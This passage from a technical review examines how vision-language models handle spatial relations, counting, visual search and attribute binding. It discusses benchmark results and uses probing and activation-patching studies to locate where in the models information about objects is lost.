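E = ½ Σ W_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖², with W_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2τ²).

The weight W_ij is large when objects i and j are close in 3D, and τ sets how quickly it falls with distance, so the penalty pushes nearby objects towards similar activations. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about real videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6% with the penalty and 29.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising distances in the 2D picture, an approach the researchers base on Kang and colleagues' spatial IDs, gave 28.7%.

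The comparison suggests that 3D distances provide useful information that distances in the picture don't. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers report results for the best of several penalty strengths, which they compared on VSI-Bench itself. At a third of that strength, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.3%, and at three times that strength it scored 28.6%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

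## Counting and visual search in crowded scenes

To answer a counting question, a model has to include every object in the scene exactly once, whereas questions about spatial relations usually concern two or three objects.

### When counting requires binding

Suppose a scene has ten objects, of which five are blue and five are spheres. It may contain five blue spheres or none at all. If a scene has N objects, B of them blue and S of them spheres, the number x of blue spheres can lie anywhere in the range

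max(0, B + S − N) ≤ x ≤ min(B, S).

A model that stored only a total for each colour and each shape would have to guess within this range, so counting blue spheres requires attribute binding.

Counting all the objects in a scene doesn't require a model to bind colours to shapes. If it swaps the colours of a cube and a sphere, it still gets the right total. But the model does have to keep the objects apart, which researchers call individuation. One sphere may cover nine patches of the image, and two identical spheres may cover eighteen. To get from eighteen patches to the answer "two", the model needs to represent which patches belong together. This is also a form of binding, but it links patches to objects instead of colours to shapes.

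In some images, a model could skip even this step and estimate the number of objects from the total area they cover. If all the spheres look the same size and none hides another, ten cover twice as much of the image as five. Crowded scenes also look like textures, and a denser texture usually means more objects.

### Excluding area and texture

An experimenter can keep the total area constant by shrinking the objects as their number grows. For n discs of radius r the area is nπr², so r must equal R/√n for some fixed R. But the total length of the outlines is then 2πrn = 2πR√n, which grows with n. Keeping the total outline constant requires r = R/n, which makes the total area shrink as n grows. It therefore makes sense to mix images with constant object size, constant total area and constant total outline, so that estimating the count from any one of these quantities fails on some images.

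The experimenter can exclude texture as a cue to number by varying the spacing of the objects, as in tests for crowding. Adding other kinds of objects also helps, but only if their number varies independently of the number of objects to be counted. If every image has as many blue discs as red ones, the total area of the discs is still proportional to the number of red discs.

The renderer records each object's visible pixels, so the experimenter can select images in which the objects' total visible area is unrelated to their number.

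### Searching for one feature or a combination

Visual search is a related test that doesn't require counting. In disjunctive search, a single feature distinguishes the target from the other objects, as when a red square appears among blue squares. In conjunctive search, only a combination of features distinguishes it, as when a red square appears among blue squares and red circles. People find a disjunctive target quickly however many other objects there are, an effect called pop-out. According to *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), the distinction between the two kinds of search is highly reliable across humans and other animals.

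Campbell and colleagues gave both kinds of search to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They used flat drawings and CLEVR-like scenes rendered in Blender, with 4 to 50 distractors. Each of the four sets had 1,000 images, half of them with a target:

| Search | Distractors | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, flat | red circles | green circle |
| One feature, rendered | green spheres | red sphere |
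| Combination, flat | red Ls and green Ts | green L |
| Combination, rendered | green spheres and red cubes | red sphere |

All four models were perfect at finding a single feature, whatever the number of distractors. When the target was a combination of features, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as more were added. The results were similar for flat and rendered scenes. In the CLIP experiments, linear probes could often solve the rendered version from CLIP's image vector.

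The perfect scores show that a large number of objects is not a problem in itself. But the single feature was always a colour, which is visible even on tiny objects, while the combinations also required recognising shapes. Asking models to find a sphere among cubes of the same colour would show how much of the decline comes from difficulty recognising small shapes.

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested newer models on flat letters. The target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, the models scored as follows:

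| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

GPT-4o was at chance, in line with the earlier results, but the strongest models had almost no trouble. They also found the target when Wick blurred the letters into smears a few pixels wide. But Opus 4.8 failed a simpler test. When asked whether an image of only vertical bars contained a tilted one, it was right in just 51 of 100 cases.

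### Counting and describing the same scenes

Campbell and colleagues also had the four models count between 1 and 20 objects, again in flat and rendered scenes. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and fell sharply beyond that. Accuracy also depended on feature entropy. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worse when only one of the two varied, and worst when all the objects looked the same.

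This pattern suggests that the models weren't relying on total area, since that shortcut works best with identical objects. Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between objects with the same features, which use the same parts of the model's representation. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, and a list that runs "red star, blue cross, green circle" is easier to keep track of than one that repeats "red star" twelve times.

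Later results support this second explanation, because the advantage of varied objects disappears when models answer with a number alone. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested four open models on one to nine flat shapes. They report these accuracies in percent:

| Objects in the image | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
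|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour and shape | 23.7 | 39.7 | 69.8 | 90.6 |
| Different colours, same shape | 29.8 | 39.9 | 71.9 | 92.3 |
| Same colour, different shapes | 24.2 | 43.0 | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| Different colours and shapes | 26.5 | 34.6 | 71.5 | 79.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse when the shapes varied. This would be expected if the model estimated the number from total area, because a circle, a square and a triangle of the same width cover different areas. The result doesn't prove that the model counts this way, and the two experiments also used different stimuli. The objects in these "different" images still shared many features, because there were only three shapes.

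Campbell and colleagues measured interference more directly by asking the models to list every object in a scene. The flat scenes had 10 to 15 objects and the rendered ones 8 to 12. They counted the feature triplets in each scene. A feature triplet is a set of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X.

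If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

Σ (cᵢ − 1)(sᵢ − 1),

where cᵢ is the number of objects with the same colour as object i, including itself, and sᵢ is the number with the same shape. Nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes form 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets, while nine objects with nine colours and nine shapes form none. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets, both flat and rendered. This is better evidence of a binding problem than the counting results, because misplaced features change a description but not a total.

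Showing the objects in separate images also helped GPT-4V. In a visual analogy task with three pairs of flat shapes, it identified all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own.

Campbell and colleagues also take these errors as a sign that the models represent colours and shapes separately and reuse those representations across objects, which helps them handle new combinations. A model with a separate representation for every combination, such as "green triangle", couldn't mix up the parts. The researchers warn that further training on crowded scenes might remove the errors only by removing these shared representations. However, the encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained learned to bind attributes and still handled objects absent from training, which suggests that this loss isn't inevitable.

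### The comparison with brief viewing

People can count a large set by attending to the objects one at a time. When they can't do this, they are reliable only up to about four to six objects, the subitizing range. Their conjunctive search also gets worse with more objects when they have to respond quickly. Campbell and colleagues argue that VLMs resemble people under these constraints because they too process the whole scene at once rather than object by object.

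Accuracy was clearly similar, but the conditions differed. The models had no time limit and were prompted to describe each object, which is a way of going through the scene one object at a time. Their errors show that writing these descriptions didn't reliably separate the objects.

Newer models can produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wick used its length in tokens as a substitute for reaction time and compared it with published data on people:

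| Increase for each additional object | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, reaction time | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning tokens | 4.98 | 2.94 |

People take longer to decide that a target is absent than to find one, because they have to check more of the display. GPT-5.5 used more tokens when a target was present, perhaps because it writes a justification after finding it. Opus 4.8 mostly used about five tokens regardless of the number of letters, so token counts are weak evidence of how it searches.

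Reasoning seems to help models count. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how many flat dots a model can count before its accuracy falls below 80%. Turning off reasoning lowered this limit from 7 dots to 2 for GPT-5 mini and from 7 to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is consistent with models needing step-by-step processing to count more than a few objects.

### How newer models count

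Jia and colleagues tested nine models, including several released in 2026. Their dot images show black discs on a white background in regular, random or clustered arrangements. The table lists each model's counting range and its accuracy on dot images with up to 60 dots and on photographs with 8 to 80 objects. The models answered with only a number, although some reasoned internally first.

| Model | Counting range | Dots, % correct | Photographs, % correct |
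|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72 | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66 | 22 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36 | 23 |

Most of the models still start to fail at about the same number of objects as the models of 2024, but the two strongest can count far more. The estimated counting ranges are imprecise because a few errors on small displays can shorten them considerably. For example, the 95% confidence interval is 6 to 50 objects for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for 150 dots, so its result isn't comparable with an estimate a person makes at a glance.

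To see how counts go wrong, Jia and colleagues had the models place a numbered mark on each object. In the photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed objects much more often than they marked them twice. Of every 100 objects, Flash-Lite missed 38.1 and marked 4.4 twice, while Pro missed 28.7 and marked 1.8 twice. Flash-Lite was also inconsistent when it counted without marks, giving the same number for an image and its mirror image only 36.4% of the time.

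Wick tested whether models could count one to four Ts among up to 31 similar-looking Ls. Opus 4.8 counted correctly in 96.7% of the images and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%. But four targets are too few to test the range in which counting becomes difficult for most models.

The controlled images in both studies are flat. The photographs that Jia and colleagues used show real 3D scenes, and even the best models gave the correct count for only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. But photographs differ from dot images in many ways, so these results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from objects hiding one another or varying in apparent size.

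### From image tokens to the last prompt token

*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patching to trace how a count reaches the answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The images show one to ten black dots on a white background. The model gives the correct count 76% of the time and is off by at most one 96% of the time.

In one experiment, researchers made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They patched activations from the five-dot image into the model's processing of the three-dot image and checked whether the answer changed from "three" to "five".

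Replacing the image tokens changed the answer up to about layer 15 of the language model's 28 layers. After that, their effect dropped sharply and the last token of the prompt had the most influence, peaking at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect at any layer. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that for left and right, the words for the two objects contained the objects' locations in the middle layers.

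To see when the number word emerges, Che and colleagues converted each layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The correct number began to appear among the ten most likely words in layers 19 to 26 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same transfer of influence from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lost influence, but the last prompt token didn't take over.

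Patching individual attention heads showed that 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%) clearly affected the count. Some of them, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and produce output related to number words. Others, in later layers, attend mainly to the text and collect information that earlier heads have transferred.

The experiment shows where the information travels, but not whether it is a count. Every dot has the same radius, so five dots also cover five thirds of the area of three, and the patch transfers this difference too. Each dot also sits in the middle of its own 28 by 28 pixel square, the area that one image token covers in this model, so the task never requires the model to group several tokens into one object. Pairs that differ in the number of dots but not in total area would remove the first problem, and objects that span several tokens would remove the second.

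### Comparing the represented count with the answer

El-Shangiti and colleagues asked whether a model that gives the wrong number still represents the right one. They trained some probes to predict the true count from the activations of the last text token, and others to predict the model's own answer. Most kinds of probe scored above 80 on F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed and false detections. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they scored nearly 100.

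If F1 is close to plain accuracy here, the probe can often recover the true count when the model errs. InternVL2-4B answers 39% of the images correctly on average, so a probe that is right on 80% of them must be right on at least (80 − 39)/(100 − 39), or 67%, of the images that the model gets wrong. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer.

But the shapes have a fixed size, so a probe may detect their total area instead of their number. Che and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier probing studies, arguing that with such simple images a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the language model processes the input.

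El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space that the two kinds of probe used. The directions were almost at right angles for nonlinear probes, which they interpret as a mismatch between the represented count and the answer. But nonlinear probes can also differ because their weights start from different random values. Comparing two probes trained on the same labels from different starting weights would show how much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

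To test whether these directions affect the answer, the researchers added the probe's direction for the true count to InternVL2-1B's activations and subtracted its direction for the model's wrong answer. On images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions never helped. The last text token therefore influences the answer in the expected way. But the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the direction, so the improvement doesn't show that the model already had the right count.

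### Counting stones on Go boards

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small VLM whose training they could fully control. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in images of Go boards. It was always right with up to 49 stones but always wrong with 50 or more, when it often answered "49", "5" or "6", or gave no answer.

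To check whether the vision encoder still detected the stones, the researchers trained a linear probe f to predict whether each position i had a black stone, using only boards with up to 49. They then added up its predictions over the 361 positions:

N_H = Σ f(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the image token for position i. The sum matched the true number of stones even on boards with 120. In another test, the model had to decide whether a board had as many stones as a text had characters. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity but can't connect it to the right number word.

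Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy fell quickly above five stones and was close to zero by 15. But the count from probes on the vision encoder was off by less than 0.1 on average, and probes on the first 40 layers of the language model stayed above 99% accurate.

These probes show that the model represents individual stones, but the researchers add them up, and a model could represent every stone without computing the total. The comparison test is better evidence that the model computes a total, although a rough estimate may be enough to reach 70%, depending on how different the numbers were. The researchers ran that test only on the small model.

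The explanation is also less convincing for Qwen3-VL. The small model failed on object counts that never appeared in its training images, but Qwen3-VL's training data almost certainly included many images with six or seven objects, so something else must make those counts difficult.

Pang and colleagues controlled for total area by adding white stones whose number differed from that of the black ones by up to 30. This prevents the model from using the combined area of all the stones. But the area covered by black stones is still proportional to their number, because all the stones are the same size.

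### Where the three accounts agree and differ

All three studies find that the image tokens contain useful information about the objects and that errors can arise later, in the language model. None of them used rendered scenes to study counting. Che and colleagues used CLEVR only to compare the heads involved in counting with those involved in spatial relations.

| | Che and colleagues | El-Shangiti and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
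|---|---|---|---|
| Images | black dots | coloured flat shapes | Go boards |
| Objects to count | 1–10 | 1–9 | up to 120 (small model) or 20 (Qwen3-VL) |
| Main method | activation patching | probes and steering | probes and comparison tasks |
| Suggested problem | larger counts overlap inside the model | the answer doesn't match the represented count | quantities don't connect to number words |

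The three studies disagree about how precisely the model represents larger numbers. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen2.5-VL's activations, Che and colleagues found separate clusters for one to four dots but increasing overlap for larger numbers. They suggest this overlap is why the model can only estimate larger numbers. The other two studies found accurate information about larger numbers and attribute the problem to how the model turns it into an answer. The overlap may come partly from the plot, since clusters that are separate in thousands of dimensions can overlap when plotted in two.

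The studies also examined different tokens. El-Shangiti and colleagues read a single number from the last text token, while Pang and colleagues added up predictions for each position in the image. Both results could be correct if the model detects every stone but makes mistakes when combining the detections into a total. To check this, researchers could train one probe to read the total from the last prompt token and test it on larger numbers than it was trained on. Holding the total visible area constant in rendered scenes would also show whether the probe reads the number of objects or the amount of colour.

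## Where in the model the information is lost

In the counting studies, a probe recovers the number of stones from the vision encoder, but the model writes the wrong number, so the researchers conclude that the error arises after the encoder. Researchers reason the same way about colours and spatial relations. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the probe does and on what "lost" means.

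### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can read a property of the scene from the model's activations at stage A.
2. The model gives a wrong answer about that property.
3. Every later stage receives the image only through A.
4. Therefore, the model loses the property after A.

The third premise holds for an ordinary VLM if A is the complete output of the vision encoder, because the language model has no other access to the picture. Let Y be the property, B a later stage and R the answer to a fixed question. Then

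I(Y; A) ≥ I(Y; B) ≥ I(Y; R).

Each processing stage in the model can discard information about the scene but can't add any. If a stage's output determines the number of spheres but the model's answer doesn't reflect that number, the error occurred after that stage.

The pixels come before A, so they contain at least as much information as A. A large enough network trained on the pixels could count the spheres too. A successful probe at A therefore shows that the encoder has preserved the information needed to determine the property, but not that the model has computed the property by that stage.

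Information may be lost because a later stage removes it, or because the model doesn't extract it even though it is still available. CLIP's failure with swapped captions is partly of the second kind, since LABCLIP corrects much of it on rendered scenes with a single matrix, without changing the encoders.

A probe can be right where the model is wrong even when both have the same information. The probe learns the experimenter's labels during training, while the model has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the question. If the experimenter labels a colour "gold" and the model answers "yellow", the probe will be scored as right and the model as wrong.

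### Controls for each step

A probe with many adjustable weights may compute the property itself or memorise the answers. Researchers can check for memorisation with a control task, in which they give each combination of objects an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict it. Suppose every image of a red cube beside a blue sphere gets the label "green", and every image of a blue cube beside a red sphere gets the label "yellow". A probe that predicts such labels on new images of the same combinations has memorised the combinations. The difference

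selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

shows how much of the probe's success memorisation can't explain. Holding out combinations, as Koishigarina and colleagues did with CLIP, serves the same purpose.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe has learned a general calculation, such as adding up all the blue patches. To test for this, researchers can train the same probe on the pixels or on an encoder with random weights. If the probe does equally well on that input, the trained encoder hasn't made the property any easier to read.

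A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because it may have too little training data or receive an average of many tokens when only a few encode the property. Before concluding that the information is missing, researchers should try a probe that can select tokens and check whether its accuracy is still rising as they add training examples.

Finally, the model may never use the information that the probe decodes. Activation patching can test this. The experimenter runs the model on a scene it gets wrong and replaces the suspect activations with those from a scene it gets right that has the same correct answer. If the answer becomes correct, the error arose at or before that point. The experiment also needs a control patch of the same size, because a large change can alter the answer whatever its content, as random vectors did in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

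### One scene from pixels to answer

Suppose a rendered scene shows a red cube on the left and two blue spheres on the right, one partly in front of the other. The question is "How many blue spheres are to the right of the red cube?" A model that answers "one" may have failed at any of these stages:

| Stage | What could go wrong | What test would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | The patch tokens represent the two spheres as one blue region. | Train a probe that can select patch tokens, and test it on new arrangements. |
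| Pooling or compression | Combining tokens removes the boundary between the spheres. | Apply the same kind of probe before and after this step. |
| Connector | Its output contains both spheres, but in a form the language model can't use. | Probe the output, then train only the language model. |
| Language-model layers | The model retrieves the position of only one sphere. | Patch in activations from a scene with two well-separated spheres. |
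| Output | The last layers favour "two", but the model writes "one". | Compare the scores of both words layer by layer, and ask for a yes or no instead. |

Contrastive models pool the image into a single vector. Many generative VLMs only merge small groups of neighbouring tokens, for example four into one, and pass on the rest of the layout. In some models, the connector does this merging.

The language model also keeps the image tokens while it processes the question. If the last token of the prompt doesn't contain the number of spheres at layer 10, a later layer can still retrieve it from the image tokens. So a failed probe on the last token doesn't show that the whole model has lost the number.

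### Reading a colour grid

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) applies the argument to flat grids of coloured squares. The model receives a 512 by 512 pixel image and a key such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the whole grid as a matrix of numbers. The grids have no occlusion or perspective, but the model has to link every colour to its place.

For InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers also trained a probe on the vision encoder's patch tokens, before the model merges them. They stretched or shrank the map of tokens to match the grid and had the probe predict the colour of each cell. The table shows the percentage of cells that each model and each probe got right on grids with three colours, where guessing gives 33%:

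| Grid | InternVL's answer | Qwen's answer | Probe on InternVL | Probe on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | – | – |
| 6×6 | 97.9 | 69.6 | – | – |
| 9×9 | 65.1 | 40.0 | – | – |
| 12×12 | 35.7 | 34.6 | – | – |
| 20×20 | – | – | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 32×32 | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 48×48 | – | – | 98.8 | 72.3 |
| 64×64 | – | – | 69.3 | 54.8 |

The models perform near chance on a grid with 144 cells, while the probes recover all 1,024 cells of a denser one. Zhang and colleagues call this gap "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

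The probe's task is much easier than the model's. Both encoders produce 32 × 32 patch tokens, so in a 32 × 32 grid each cell coincides with one patch, and the probe only has to classify that patch's colour. It learns to do this from 8,000 grids, or about eight million labelled cells. The researchers liken the probe to a linear classifier, but it has a nonlinear hidden layer of 512 units. This probably matters little here, since a simple classifier could also identify the colours from the pixels. The result is still enough to show that the encoder preserves the colours and their positions.

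The probe doesn't show where the failure occurs after the point where it was placed. Both models merge each 2 × 2 group of patch tokens into one after that point, so the information could be lost in the merging, in the language model or when the model writes the matrix. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model fails to preserve, access or express the information.

The cells are too large for merging to be a likely cause of Qwen's early errors. In a 6×6 grid, each cell is about 85 pixels wide and a merged token covers a square 32 pixels wide, so every cell contains at least one merged token that covers no other cell. Qwen still gets 30% of the cells wrong, even though merging doesn't have to mix two colours in those tokens.

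Several results suggest that the information is lost while the model writes its answer. Both open models become less accurate from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write the matrix, although accuracy recovers somewhat near the end. Raising the number of colours from three to ten improves Qwen's accuracy on 6×6 grids from 69.6% to 82.2%, even though guessing becomes harder and the probes get worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model loses track of its position in the grid more easily when many cells look alike.

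Gemini 3 Pro's errors fit this explanation too. On 20×20 grids, it gets 84.3% of the cells right and copies 47.3% of the grids perfectly. If it misread each cell independently, it would almost never get all 400 right. Its accuracy on the remaining grids averages about 70%. A model that skipped one cell and shifted all the following ones would produce this pattern, because the cells before the skip would be right and those after it would be right only by chance.

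Some of the lowest scores may have nothing to do with vision. GPT-5-mini gets 0% of cells right at 32×32, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so it probably didn't produce a matrix that the researchers could score. Their general formula limits answers to 2,048 tokens, which is only two for each of the 1,024 cells, including commas and brackets.

Researchers could outline one cell of the grid and ask the model for its colour. If the model answers correctly wherever the outline is, the failure lies in tracking positions over a long answer; otherwise, the problem arises before the model starts writing its answer.

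### Larger models and retrained encoders

A better encoder doesn't reliably produce better answers. InternVL3.5-38B has a vision encoder with 6 billion parameters, and the 14B version has one with 300 million. On 64×64 grids, the probe's accuracy rises from 69.3% with the small encoder to 73.3% with the large one. But on 12×12 grids, the 38B model gets 39.6% of the cells right, compared with 46.2% for the 14B model.

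The Qwen models show the opposite mismatch. A probe can recover 81.6% of a 48×48 grid from the encoder in the 2B and 4B versions, but only 72.3% from the encoder in the 8B and 32B versions. The 32B version still writes 62.4% of a 12×12 grid correctly, far more than the 8B version, which has the same kind of encoder. The improvement must come mainly from the language model or from its training.

Zhang and colleagues also compared encoders before and after VLM training. The probe recovered 75.4% of a 32×32 grid from the original SigLIP 2 encoder and 100% from the version in Qwen3-VL-8B. On a 48×48 grid, recovery from InternVL's small encoder rose from 70.9% to 98.8%. Researchers therefore can't infer what a generative VLM's encoder preserves from tests of the original contrastive model.

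Many of the places in the image where the Qwen probe has low accuracy are also weak in the original encoder, so training didn't remove every weakness. Accuracy peaks at 32×32 and 48×48, where the cells align regularly with the patches, and drops when patch boundaries cut through more of the cells. In rendered scenes, moving a small object by a few pixels could therefore change how well the encoder represents it. Researchers should vary exact positions before attributing an error to the object or its colour.

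### Counting rendered blocks

Flat grids can't show whether perspective and occlusion cause problems. An experiment from October 2026 uses rendered 3D objects and follows the information one stage further, to the language model's input. Each of the 100 test objects consists of 10 to 15 connected cubes in 4 to 12 colours. The model gets views of the object from two opposite sides and has to count the cubes of each colour. An answer is correct only if every count is right.

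People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, although only 30 people were tested, with one object each. The best of 16 models, Gemma4-31B with reasoning, reached 7.2%. GPT-5 scored 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. The strict scoring rule explains only part of these low scores. Without reasoning, the 12 open models gave the right count for only 32.5% of the colours present, and most of their wrong counts were too high. They may have double-counted cubes visible from both sides.

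The researchers asked about each colour separately to test whether the length of the answer was the problem. Accuracy on the colours that were present rose only from 32.5% to 33.2%, so losing track during a long answer can't be the main cause here, though it may be with the grids.

When they also showed Qwen3.5-27B the same cubes as separate flat tiles, its accuracy on complete answers rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Most of the remaining errors confused gold with yellow. When the researchers counted the two as one colour, accuracy was 89.8% on the tiles and 6.0% on the 3D objects. The model can therefore count a dozen coloured squares and write down the result. The tiles remove occlusion, perspective and the second view at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these causes the difficulty.

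### Probes before and after the connector

The researchers then trained probes to predict the colour counts, using 800 new objects from the same generator. One type of probe was linear and received the average of the tokens from each view. Another used attention to select tokens, and a third let every token contribute to the count of each colour and added up the contributions. These are the percentages of test objects for which all the counts were right:

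| Source of the answer | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without reasoning | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Encoder, linear probe on averages | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Encoder, attention probe | 61.7 | 44.7 |
| Encoder, sum over tokens | 77.0 | 37.3 |
| Connector output, linear probe on averages | 21.0 | – |
| Connector output, attention probe | 65.0 | – |
| The model after training only its language model | 68.6 | – |

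Qwen's connector reduces 676 tokens per view to 169, but the attention probe does about as well after this step (65.0%) as before it (61.7%). The connector can't add information about the object, so the slight rise comes either from the connector making the counts easier to read or from variation between training runs. The grid study lacks this measurement. The result suggests that merging tokens isn't the main problem, at least for this model and task.

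The probe is right on 65% of the objects and the model on 3%. Even if the probe is right on every object the model gets right, it is also right on (65 − 3)/(100 − 3), or about 64%, of the objects the model gets wrong. So in most of the model's failures, the language model's input contained enough information for the correct answer.

However, the probes may do much of the counting themselves. The attention probe can combine the two views and learn not to count a cube twice, and the probe that sums over tokens can learn how much visible surface usually corresponds to one cube. Both can learn which counts are typical, because the test objects come from the same generator as the training set. Their success shows that the counts can be calculated from the tokens, but the encoder and connector may not have calculated them.

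The experiment also shows how easily a probe's failure can be mistaken for the model's. Linear probes on averaged features, trained on only about 80 objects, got at most 3.5% of the objects completely right. The attention probe at the connector got 28.0% right with 200 training objects, 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800. Its accuracy was still rising, so the tokens may contain more information than the probe recovered.

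Training the language model on the same 800 objects, with the encoder and the connector frozen, raised Qwen's accuracy to 68.6%. This is strong evidence that the frozen visual input contains enough information for much more accurate answers. The original gap was between a probe trained on 800 labelled examples and a model trained on none, and with the same training the two do about equally well. The gap may therefore mean that the original model never learned to calculate the counts from this kind of input, rather than that it lost them at a particular layer.

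The model's training doesn't transfer well to a related question. When asked which colours were most common, the trained model was right for only 35.0% of the objects using the images, but for 74.2% using its own colour counts as text instead. Even for objects whose cubes it had counted correctly, it named the most common colours from the images only 40.8% of the time. The model can therefore answer one question correctly from the images and still fail on another whose answer follows from the first.

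The researchers didn't probe the layers of the language model, so they don't know where in it the calculation fails. The patching studies in earlier sections found layers that retrieve positions, features and counts, but mostly with flat shapes. Running the same interventions on these rendered objects, before and after training, would show whether training repairs an existing mechanism or creates a new one.

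### How a caption loses its relation

A contrastive model can also lose information on the text side. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tests this with edited captions instead of rendered scenes. The paper takes descriptions of photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their relations, and turns them into captions of simple sentences, usually five. Each edit changes one relation, such as "on" to "beneath", or one colour. The images stay the same, and the main tests don't use them.

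They trained a linear probe to name the relation or colour from the original captions and tested it on the edited ones. Their score is the probability that the probe names the new value, minus chance:

score = P(new value) − 1/number of classes.

With 16 relations and 12 colours, the highest possible scores are 0.938 and 0.917. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of probe a list of how often each word occurs in the caption. These are the results for the last layer of a small CLIP model:

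| What the probe receives | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, which CLIP uses for matching | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Tokens of the edited word itself | 0.917 | 0.930 |

The final token preserves almost as much information about the colour as the word counts do, but less than a fifth as much about the relation. A probe at the relation word's position identifies the relation almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that CLIP loses the relation when it condenses the sentence into one vector. A probe with two hidden layers raised the spatial score only from 0.066 to 0.086 on the same data split, so a nonlinear code is unlikely to explain the low score.

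The contrast between 0.930 and 0.070 exaggerates the loss. A five-sentence caption usually contains several relations, and nothing in it indicates which one the researchers will edit. Neither the probe on the final token nor the probe on word counts receives this information, and the word-count probe predicts the right relation in only 63% of the original captions. The probe on the edited word does receive it, because its input is taken from that word.

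A test with only the edited sentence removes this ambiguity. The word counts then reach the maximum of 0.938, while the average of all tokens scores 0.702 and the final token 0.487. CLIP still loses about half the information about the relation, but only 2% of the information about colour. This is better evidence of a loss during pooling, and also shows that much of the original gap came from caption length.

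The amount of training data may matter too. The probe had about 1,200 training captions for 16 relations. So few examples are enough to learn a relation from word counts, where it corresponds to one or a few entries, but they may not be enough with CLIP, which may spread the relation over many dimensions. The researchers didn't report whether the score rises with more captions, as it did for the rendered blocks.

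### Word order and the image

The high score at the relation's own tokens shows little more than that the model can still identify the word "beneath" there. The model may not represent what is beneath what. To test whether it does, the researchers swapped the two objects, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", for example, and trained a probe to distinguish original captions from swapped ones. The probe was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% from word counts alone.

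They describe this as a weak trace of word order and an upper limit on what CLIP encodes. But the test doesn't measure word order well. Even if a vector recorded the order perfectly, the probe could pick out which of two grammatical sentences a person originally wrote only by how plausible each one is. A better test would have the probe identify which object is on top, with each object appearing in each role equally often.

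In 250 relation edits scored with images, CLIP gave the original caption the higher score only 34% of the time. This confirms that its matching doesn't follow these relations. A rate below 50% also suggests that some replacement words score higher whatever the picture shows, so the rate isn't a clean measure of what the image encoder represents.

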